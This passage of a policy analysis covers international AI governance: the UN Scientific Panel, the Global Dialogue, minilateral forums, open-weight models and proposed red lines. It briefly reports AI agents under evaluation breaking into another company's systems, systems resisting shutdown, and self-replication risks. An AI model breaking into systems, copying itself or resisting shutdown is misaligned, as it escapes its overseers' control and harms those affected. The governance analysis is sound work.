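Tucker and colleagues stress that they have found no evidence of capture, and Dignum sat on the Advisory Body that recommended creating the Panel. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) goes further and alleges close ties between the Panel and donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Publishing the declarations would help readers judge such allegations and would require few resources.

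The Panel's independence from governments was the more divisive issue in the negotiations. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have more say in nominations. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed principles, states adopted a vague resolution and left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure. Oweke thinks too much government involvement damages scientific credibility, but that scientists who work in complete isolation from governments risk producing findings that policymakers ignore.

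Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments can filter the Panel's text as they do the IPCC's summary. The Panel has largely answered this point, since its preliminary report states that members had full discretion over the content. Their question about who sets the agenda is harder to dismiss, since the Panel does not explain how it ranked its topics. Tucker and colleagues think the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk mirrors the research interests of the Panel's most prominent members. Suspicion of governments also remains. When the Assembly appointed the members, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

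Reporters at the launch repeatedly asked the co-chairs why the Panel made no policy recommendations. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and "pollute" its ability to provide evidence. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, as the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had shown. Ressa said that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. An AFP reporter objected that climate scientists had spent years describing the problem without prescribing anything, and that this approach had not worked. Bengio answered that the Global Dialogue has the political mandate, and that members remain free to speak about policy outside the Panel.

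The IPCC example supports only part of Bengio's argument. The IPCC does not prescribe policies either, yet governments still fight over the wording of its summary because they have to approve it. The Panel is therefore protected from such fights mainly because no government approves its text. The ban on recommendations may still help the Panel keep the trust of governments with opposing policies, but it also brings criticism that the Panel can do little about. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, for example, faults the report for describing the concentration of AI in a few firms without proposing reforms to redistribute control.

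Other criticisms concern the science itself. The Panel is supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, but Tucker and colleagues argue that its report obscures differences among its members. The report presents conflicting studies on topics such as employment, but it doesn't show how many members doubted a given finding or why. They also point out that the Panel warns against relying on developers' assessments of their own models but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers. Some reliance on developers is unavoidable while companies control access, but the Panel could label their results and say how much it trusts them.

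Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticises the Panel's definition of AI because it describes systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. Salvaggio fears that policies based on this definition will overlook developers' responsibility. However, as Salvaggio acknowledges, the Panel also says in the same report that decisions about design and deployment are the main causes of harm. Governments that read beyond the definition are therefore unlikely to overlook that responsibility.

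### When clear evidence comes too late

The Panel describes an "evidence dilemma": governments should base their decisions about AI on evidence, but the technology moves so fast that conclusive evidence may arrive too late to act on. This is also a problem for the Panel, because its purpose is to supply evidence.

Annual publication lengthens the delay. A minister who opens the preliminary report in April 2027, just before its successor appears, will read figures that are eleven months old. If the length of task that AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will be roughly three to seven times what it was at the time of those figures. Parts of the report became outdated much sooner. In July the Panel still listed complex, multi-step projects among the limitations of AI systems, and in September OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. One success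 does not show that such systems are reliable, but within ten weeks a government relying on the July text would have badly underestimated what they could do.

More frequent reports would remove only part of the delay, because the research also takes time. Bengio noted at the launch that studies of AI and jobs take a year or two, during which the systems improve, so even a Panel that published more often would be summarising studies of older models.

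Other findings age more slowly. Test scores can change in a month, but developers will keep designing their own safety tests, and most governments will remain short of technical staff, until laws or institutions change. An annual report is well suited to these slower findings, which are probably most useful to countries with no frontier developers and few experts. The American and Chinese governments can get newer information from domestic companies, so the Panel is more valuable to them as the source of a text that neither government wrote.

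The Panel publishes thematic briefs on urgent matters. It published the first on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems that summer. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned of three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. According to Bengio, all three came together outside a laboratory in this case. The Panel found that stopping the agents gave no assurance that people could control more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety.

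The brief shows that the Panel can respond within a season, but members released it as an advance, unedited version, and Oweke had noted in June that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The tone was also uneven. The press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", while on the same day several members warned against apocalyptic language, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. In that article, Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, on which experts still disagree. Tucker and colleagues had asked for the same distinction in July, proposing that the Panel state its confidence in each finding. These statements would be especially useful in a brief, which governments may read while still deciding how to respond.

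A brief of this kind still comes after the event, which is good enough for an incident that people can stop and study, but not for a catastrophe that they cannot reverse. To help before such an event, the Panel would have to assess what could happen as well as past results. Bengio outlined how governments could use such an assessment. They should choose policies that hold up whether progress stalls next month or accelerates as AI does more of the work of building its successors. The Panel could describe each scenario, say what the evidence cannot yet rule out, and identify the measurements that would show which one is unfolding.

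One possible early-warning indicator is the share of AI research done by AI systems. The preliminary report includes a related figure, that developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, but only the companies can say how much this speeds up their work. Early warning therefore depends on regular internal company data, which the Panel has no right to demand. It also depends on governments deciding in advance what they would do if AI's share of the research passed a certain level. The Panel can tell governments what to watch, but its mandate leaves the response to negotiations between states.

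## Where states could negotiate

Governments that accept the Scientific Panel's findings still need a forum to negotiate a response. It can be universal (open to every state), minilateral (limited to a small, selected group), or bilateral (between two states). The choice affects how quickly the talks move, whether the states that build frontier AI take part, and whether the agreement is seen as legitimate, meaning that other states accept the negotiators' right to make it.

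Universal forums have the strongest claim to legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, expect rules made by a club of countries to reflect the power of the few countries and companies that dominate AI. But universal forums are slow. If each of the 163 delegations at the first Global Dialogue had spoken for five minutes, the speeches alone would have taken more than 13 hours of a two-day meeting. Although the United States and China both belong to the UN, neither has to negotiate there. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

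Small groups of states can move faster. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal article by a former OECD official, gives two examples: the International Energy Agency, which governments set up soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. A small group can also choose its members for what they contribute, so it could in principle consist of the countries with frontier developers. But it has less claim to make rules for non-members, and it can fall apart if its strongest member leaves. According to the article, the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled when the United States withdrew.

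Talks between the United States and China would bring together the two leading AI powers but give other states no say, and even negotiations between two parties can be slow. In September 2026, the two governments discussed a mechanism for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in November that it was not yet working.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society and research attended alongside the national delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Counts of participants range from 2,200, in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, to more than 4,200, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026).

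The United States kept a low profile at the meeting. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as outside or peripheral to the event. "Peripheral" is more accurate, since a senior adviser from the White House science office spoke there about adoption and economic growth, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

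The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and human oversight. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with the skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026).

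These rankings come from people and organisations that chose to write, so they are not a representative sample. Aneja and Gupta note that more than half of the submissions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share. The governments' preference still makes sense, because most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, and many lack the compute and staff to make much use of AI. A country that wants the UN to adopt safety rules will probably have to offer these governments concessions on access in return.

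The two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They did not have to negotiate it with the delegations, so it commits nobody to anything. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where they saw views converging:

- AI could do a great deal for development, but it also has wide-ranging social, economic and ethical implications.
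- Gaps in compute, data and skills keep many countries from benefiting, so they need investment and cooperation.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Nothing on this list concerns testing or limiting frontier systems, although most groups outside government had put safety first. The co-chairs, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those differences cover most of what negotiators would have to settle: what to regulate, what to do first, and which body should do it.

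States were also divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, while the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly based their approach on human rights law. Omitting the phrase does not prove opposition to it, since Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77 and China and had spoken for the bloc at the UN earlier in the year. EJIL: Talk! argues that the Dialogue could most plausibly produce commitments on universal access to AI, which nearly every delegation could support.

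### What the second Dialogue can agree

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Unlike their predecessors, they have to hold consultations between governments and "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

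States considered a stronger version of this task. Under a July 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025), diplomats would have held "intergovernmental negotiations to elaborate a declaration", which companies and other stakeholders could also have endorsed. In the final resolution, the UN General Assembly replaced the negotiations with consultations and dropped the declaration. Governments could still reach a specific common understanding, for example that developers should test certain models before release, without formally promising to require such tests.

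The Dialogue also has little time. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a Brookings Institution forum in July pointed out that the Assembly had given the Scientific Panel a three-year term but had authorised only one more Dialogue. States will therefore receive the Dialogue's first agreed text at the same review where they decide whether the Dialogue continues. In more than 500 of the written submissions, contributors asked for it to continue.

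Camelli and de Mooij, who work at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had proposed a more ambitious use of the two meetings. They want states to negotiate a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes, each of which would deliver one outcome:

1. **Frontier AI evaluation.** A common framework for testing models, with shared risk categories and thresholds above which developers must disclose information.
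2. **Information integrity.** A declaration on authentic content, elections, the duties of online platforms and human oversight.
3. **Access to infrastructure.** Regional hubs, shared compute and multilingual datasets, with a voluntary trust fund.
4. **AI in public administration.** Minimum standards for how governments buy, audit and oversee AI systems.
5. **Compatible regulation.** A minimum standard for documentation, with templates that help countries recognise each other's rules.
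6. **Coherent institutions.** A map of existing bodies and three options for coordinating them: a council, an inter-agency mechanism or an observatory.

The plan would take 24 months: six to settle the scope, twelve to develop the annexes, and six to turn them into a text for the General Assembly. But Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", so states would have to change its character or negotiate the text elsewhere. Camelli and de Mooij also expect the Scientific Panel to define test protocols for the evaluation framework and recommend benchmarks for releasing models, but the Panel may not recommend policy and cannot demand data from companies. The standards for public administration look easier to achieve, because governments already control what they buy and do not need the consent of a frontier developer's home country.

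Aneja and Gupta doubt that a dialogue can achieve much. They argue that it has no legal or institutional authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments, and that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms it discusses. They want future sessions to separate those harms from questions that still need debate, and to base mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines on the documented harms. They also want the Dialogue to give regulators practical tools, such as procurement standards, that don't depend on the goodwill of powerful companies.

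They are right about the lack of authority, but a forum can negotiate a treaty without the power to enforce it, because states can leave enforcement to national governments or to a body that the treaty creates. The Dialogue's more immediate weakness is that it has no mandate to negotiate a binding text. The Assembly could give it one in 2027, but the leading AI powers could still refuse to sign the result. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy head, considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*. That leaves national laws and company policies that reach users abroad, or agreements among fewer states.

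### Summits, clubs and coalitions

States have created several minilateral forums for AI since 2023. None of them has so far placed a binding limit on frontier AI.

| Forum | Members | What they agreed | What binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | A different group each time, from 28 countries at Bletchley to more than 80 at New Delhi | Declarations, a shared scientific report and voluntary promises by companies | Nothing |
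| G7 Hiroshima process | Seven rich democracies, with the European Union | Principles, a code of conduct and a framework for company reports | Nothing |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Union, without China | Shared methods and joint tests | Nothing |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Cooperation on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals | Nothing in its founding declaration |
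| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, led by China, without the United States | To set up an organisation in Shanghai | Its founding agreement, for states that join, but no reported limits on AI |

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, participating countries commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls Britain's decision to include China prudent because wider participation can temper rivalry. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025, but the United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later.

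As more countries signed, the summits' focus moved from catastrophic risk towards adoption and development. Bletchley hosted a "Safety Summit", Paris an "Action Summit" and New Delhi an "Impact Summit". Wider participation may explain part of the change, but each host also chose its own theme.

The next summit will take place in Geneva in June 2027, a month after the second Dialogue. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) reports that Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want middle powers such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the European Union to bring a joint safety agenda to it. These countries would open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept independent audits and testing before deployment. This is one of the few proposals that would give countries without frontier developers some leverage over those that have them. The plan depends on the group staying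 together when a company offers one member early access or a new data centre.

The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) started its Hiroshima process in 2023 with principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the reporting framework that followed, companies voluntarily answer questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Officials updated the framework in May 2026 to include more sources of data. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in any of their texts at the Évian summit a month later.

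G7 leaders invited AI executives to a lunch where Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Canada was in favour, but the lunch produced nothing binding. The G7 has few members to persuade and includes the country with the strongest developers, but its record suggests that these advantages are not enough to secure a binding agreement.

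The safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models. In November 2024, the institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network lets specialists compare test methods without waiting for their governments to agree on policy. The institutes usually need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model. The US institute has agreements for such testing with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June 2026, however, President Trump ordered a separate voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models, led by the Treasury and two security agencies. Tanner and colleagues think it is unclear whether the two arrangements will connect. If the security agencies keep their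 results to themselves, the US institute may have less to share with its foreign partners.

France used the Paris Call for AI safety and security of November 2026 to try to bring governments and companies into the same agreement. Six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed it with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objects that the text is too weak. The objection seems fair, because the text has no clear means of enforcement and the American government,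 which is best placed to make Anthropic and OpenAI keep their commitments, is not a party.

Pax Silica has grown quickly but has a different purpose. The United States launched it in December 2025 with a few partners, including Japan, South Korea and Israel, to secure supplies of chips, AI technology and rare earths. Ten more joined in June 2026, among them Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union. In November, the United States and nine partners also issued a declaration against economic coercion and the theft or smuggling of sensitive technology. None of this obliges members to test their own AI models or slow their development. Participants at the Brookings forum also questioned what the initiative offers, since it has no public roadmap and limited funds. They said many signatories mainly want assurance that they will keep access to American frontier models.

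China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Its 29 signatories concluded the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). An agreement that creates an international organisation is normally a treaty, which gives WAICO a firmer legal basis than the other forums in the table. A treaty can still require little of its members, and speakers at the Brookings forum saw no clear commitments and called WAICO more of an optics exercise. They noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. The Chinese government presents WAICO as a way for countries to build their own AI capabilities rather than as an exclusive club.

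The United States and China can still agree on a text in a fairly small group. On 2 September 2026, G20 innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies. It supports innovation-friendly policy and worker training, which don't require either country to restrain its own companies.

### Several overlapping bodies

These forums might work as a system, although nobody designed them as one. The Carnegie Endowment calls such an arrangement a regime complex, meaning overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy works this way, through a framework treaty, the IPCC, several funds, development banks' climate programmes, G20 talks and networks of cities.

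Governments need to understand the science of AI, agree on standards, spread the benefits and prevent threats to security. The argument for a regime complex, made up of several institutions, is that no single institution is suited to all four tasks. Each institution can have the members its task requires, with almost every state taking part in capacity-building and perhaps a handful in security. Governments can also begin with voluntary norms before they can agree on a treaty, and revise them as the technology changes.

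A regime complex has drawbacks too. Without a coordinator, institutions duplicate each other's work and leave gaps between them. Camelli and de Mooij counted 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide by November 2025, far more than a small foreign ministry can follow. The other danger is forum shopping, in which a state that dislikes the rules in one body takes the issue to a more lenient one, or creates its own. The Carnegie Endowment considers this especially likely between rivals such as the United States and China, and cites the governance of cyberspace as a cautionary example.

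The harm from forum shopping depends on the task. A weak scientific body does not stop governments from reading the reports of a strong one. In capacity-building, competition may help, since a country courted by both Pax Silica and WAICO can ask each for a better offer. But a limit on dangerous AI development can fail if a single capable developer remains outside it. The forum-shopping objection is therefore strongest for the rules that transformative AI is most likely to need. Replacing the forums with one strong body would not solve this problem, since a state that prefers weak rules could refuse to join.

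Some proposals would keep the separate forums but connect them. At the Geneva meeting, governments discussed a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would let smaller coalitions advance on shared priorities and link their work through the UN. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) predicts that this would prevent gridlock without creating a global regulator. The European Union also wants the Dialogue to make existing initiatives compatible and avoid competing systems of rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges UN AI dialogue to unite global rules, avoid system clashes*. A speaker at the Brookings forum compared the UN's most plausible role to an orchestra conductor's. In that role, the UN could point out gaps and duplication, but it could not force a government to adopt another forum's rules.

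### A test case: openly released models

Openly released models are a hard case for a regime complex. A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, people can copy the model, modify it and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. But open release gives researchers, companies and poorer countries access to capable AI that no foreign supplier can switch off.

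Suppose some governments want every model above a certain level of capability to pass an independent safety test before its developer may publish the weights. They could take this proposal to any of the existing forums:

- **The Global Dialogue** would give it the widest hearing, but many governments there want more access to AI and might see the test as a barrier. At best, the Dialogue could produce a common understanding that testing should come before release.
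- **The G7** could coordinate national laws for American and French developers but not for Chinese ones. Some firms already use Chinese models when American ones are too expensive or unavailable, so a G7 rule might push more users towards models that nobody had tested.
- **WAICO** includes China, but participants at the Brookings forum thought China had done more for capacity-building by releasing models openly than through diplomacy. A strict test would restrict what may be its most attractive offer to other members.
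- **Pax Silica** could make it harder for outsiders to obtain the chips for training such models. It has no rules on what developers publish.
- **The safety institutes** could design the test. They can also examine published weights without the developer's permission, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

The middle powers' plan to use market access would only partly help. Governments could bar companies from selling services built on untested models, but they would struggle to stop individuals from downloading their weights.

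Forum shopping is a danger here. A government that opposed the test could reject the G7's version as the work of a Western club, take the issue to a forum where it expected no strict rule, and claim to be cooperating. One release would then defeat the rule, because copies would spread even to countries that had adopted it.

A workable rule would therefore have to begin with the United States and China, whose companies build most of the models it would cover. Participants at the Brookings forum doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues, such as responses to incidents involving open-weight models. They also noticed that Chinese developers, under commercial pressure, were becoming less uniformly open and releasing some models in stages. If that continues, China would give up less by accepting a test.

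Other states would have to join as their own companies caught up. The safety institutes could supply a common test, and the summits or the Global Dialogue could bring in more countries. Governments that rely on free models would have good reason to ask for something in return, such as compute or guaranteed access to models that had passed the test.

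## Red lines and common safety standards

Before governments could require safety tests for powerful open models, they would have to agree on how to run the tests and how capable a model must be to need one. Many campaigners want governments to go further and prohibit some uses and behaviours of AI.

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that states agree to prohibit outright. A standard is an agreed specification for building, testing or managing something. A threshold is a level of something measurable, such as compute or capability, above which a duty applies.

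If states want to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons, the red line would be a ban on deploying any AI system that gives such help. The standard would be a test, which might specify the planning tasks that untrained volunteers attempt with the model, how long they have, and how hard testers try to bypass its safeguards. The threshold would be a score on that test. For example, if volunteers completed more than 30% of the tasks, the developer would have to add safeguards and inform its government before release.

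A developer whose model scores 35% has not broken any rule, as long as the developer carries out those duties. Even with a score of 10%, a developer may still break the ban if the test missed a way of making a weapon. If a developer follows the test procedure exactly and the model later proves dangerous, the procedure needs revising.

Campaigners often use "red line" for all of these. One of their examples is OpenAI's policy of halting development of a model with critical hacking abilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. By the definitions above, this is a threshold, because development can resume once the safeguards are in place.

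### The Global Call and its proposed prohibitions

The best-known campaign for red lines, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Two civil society groups, CeSIA and The Future Society, run the campaign. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Bengio and Ressa, who now co-chair the Scientific Panel, both signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's chief information security officer and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The OpenAI and Anthropic executives signed as individuals, so their signatures do not commit their employers.

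The campaign does not endorse any particular red line, but it offers ten examples. Six concern how people use AI:

- handing over nuclear launch decisions
- killing without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring
- passing off an AI system as a human
- sexual abuse images and hidden manipulation of children
- superhuman persuasion of large populations

The other four concern what AI systems do or can do: help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication without authorisation, systems that people cannot immediately shut down, and the uncontrolled release of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. Leaving the list open made it easier for people who disagree about individual bans to sign the same text, but it also postponed the hardest negotiations.

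The organisers argue that governments can build on earlier work, since all 193 UNESCO members adopted a text against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021. But that text is only a recommendation. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, but only within the Union.

The organisers hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse some initial red lines in February 2026, that the Global Dialogue would include a list in an outcome document in July, and that states would open the way to treaty negotiations by December. As of early December, states have not agreed on a list. The campaign has held six workshops in five countries, where participants kept raising the same six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. The organisers see this as potential convergence, but it is weak evidence of what governments would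 accept. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already, and they can agree that something is dangerous without agreeing on what to ban.

A year after the launch, the organisers made a narrower request. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, 2026) asks governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves, until developers can do it safely. It also asks them to turn the limits that companies now set for themselves into a common threshold that independent experts verify. This is a more practical starting point than a list of ten prohibitions, because companies already have limits that governments could compare.

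According to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, other civil society coalitions wanted the co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue to include bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. All five overlap with the Global Call's examples, but the coalitions' list does not include self-replication or shutdown. The coalitions were mostly concerned with what governments and companies do to people with AI, and less with AI that escapes everyone's control. The co-chairs reported four areas of agreement, none of which was a prohibition.

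### Common baselines for frontier systems

Guterres has also asked for red lines, but his main proposal for frontier AI is common standards. At the opening of the Dialogue on 6 July, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He argued that incompatible national rules raise costs and protect nobody. In September he added that governments need to identify when more powerful systems require stronger safeguards, according to Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*.

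In his latest proposal, made at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). It would contain common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models (UA.News, *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). He leaves office on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

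On 21 September, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a call for mandatory testing before deployment, common standards, and a possible UN institution that would bring states together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. They did not say what the thresholds should be. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 leaders who endorsed the call, including those of Germany, Canada, South Africa and Singapore, and more than 27 had endorsed it within days. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the first list.

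Countries would find it easier to agree on the wording of common safety standards than on what that wording requires. At the Dialogue's session on safety, recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a Japanese government adviser said his team had compared the G7's Hiroshima framework with the one used in Southeast Asia and found far more agreement than conflict. But a representative of Infosys, an Indian technology company that works under many countries' rules, warned that such comparisons can mislead. He said that "transparency" appears in both an ISO standard and the EU's AI Act, but the ISO standard requires a company to be able to explain its model, while the Act requires it to produce evidence such as system logs. When his company tried using AI to match the rules, it found that it had to compare them two or three levels deeper, at the level of individual controls.

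Costa Rica's speaker proposed starting with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages, all before the 2027 Dialogue. Testing in several languages matters because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language with little training data. She noted that institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. Whoever has the models and the compute has the most influence over which risks testers measure, so a common test could in effect be an American or Chinese one.

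Countries could use the same test but set different thresholds for requiring safeguards. Two governments might accept the same measurement of a model's hacking ability, with one requiring extra safeguards at a score of 40 and the other at 60. Developers would save money, and each government could use the other's results. Common testing is therefore a realistic goal for states that disagree about how cautious to be, but it would not stop developers from moving to the more permissive country.

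### Three candidate red lines

A prohibition is easiest to enforce when states can define a breach, observe it, and identify who committed it. Three of the Global Call's examples differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Candidate | Defining a breach | Observing it | Attributing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous launch of nuclear weapons | Clear, except when a human only approves a machine's advice | Nearly impossible before a launch | Easy to trace to a state, but not to a machine |
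| Self-replication without authorisation | Depends on what counts as authorisation | Possible for the developer or the host, hard for others | Hard if the weights are public |
| Systems that people cannot shut down | Needs a time limit and a rule about copies | Partly possible through drills | Easy, unless the weights are public |

The core of the nuclear red line is that a human must decide whether to launch. This rule is hard to apply when an officer has four minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation. The officer is formally in control but may have no way to check the recommendation. Outsiders could not tell how much the officer relied on it, because states closely guard their nuclear command systems and could change the software within hours of an inspection.

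This is nevertheless the red line on which the two leading AI powers have come closest to agreement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. An official Chinese summary made the same point. This was the first time China had made it, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024). The leaders could probably make this promise without any means of checking it because they have their own reasons to keep it, since no president wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

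Self-replication is harder to define. The example in the Global Call covers systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". An agent that can rent a server and copy files may already be capable of replicating, even if it never does so, so a ban on the ability would cover many more systems than a ban on the act. It is also unclear what counts as authorisation. If a customer tells an agent to keep a website running whatever happens, and the agent copies itself to a second server, the customer might or might not have authorised the copy. Self-improvement raises the same problem inside companies where AI already writes most new code.

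A developer could observe replication in its own data centre by monitoring where the model's weights go. Once a copy runs elsewhere, the company renting out the servers might see only an ordinary customer. Investigators who obtained the copy could compare its weights with the developer's. But if the developer had published those weights, the investigators would still not know whether the system had copied itself or a person had copied it and blamed the system.

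A ban on systems that people cannot shut down is the easiest of the three to test, because an inspector can order a shutdown and time it. States would first have to define "immediately" in seconds or minutes. They would also have to decide whether the rule applies to every copy of a model. If it does, openly released models would violate it, since nobody can switch off copies on thousands of private computers, but limiting it to systems a company runs itself would leave out the copies that are hardest to stop.

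A successful drill also shows only that the switch works when the system doesn't resist, and the Scientific Panel reported cases of resistance. The companies that signed the Paris Call in November promised shutdown mechanisms, but Stanciuc points out that they didn't agree on shared risk limits. Each company can therefore still decide when to use the switch.

### Whether to ban first and define later

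One objection to red lines is that vague prohibitions are hard to enforce. If states ban "manipulative" AI without defining the term, companies can claim their products are merely persuasive, and governments can accuse only their rivals of breaking the ban. A vague ban may even do harm, because cautious developers will avoid anything close to what it prohibits while less cautious ones continue.

Supporters can reply that states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War without first settling how to tell a weapons programme from vaccine research or how to inspect one. The convention, in force since 1975, banned biological agents that had no peaceful justification. But the Soviet Union, which had joined it, ran a huge secret weapons programme for most of the next two decades. The precedent therefore shows that states can agree on a ban before they have a test for violations,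 though it gives much less reason to think that such a ban will restrain a government that wants to cheat.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 had lists of chemicals and an inspectorate from the start. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the convention's verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. AI rules need to be equally precise, perhaps more so, because the people who must obey them are mostly engineers in private companies, who need to know before an expensive training run whether the resulting model will be legal.

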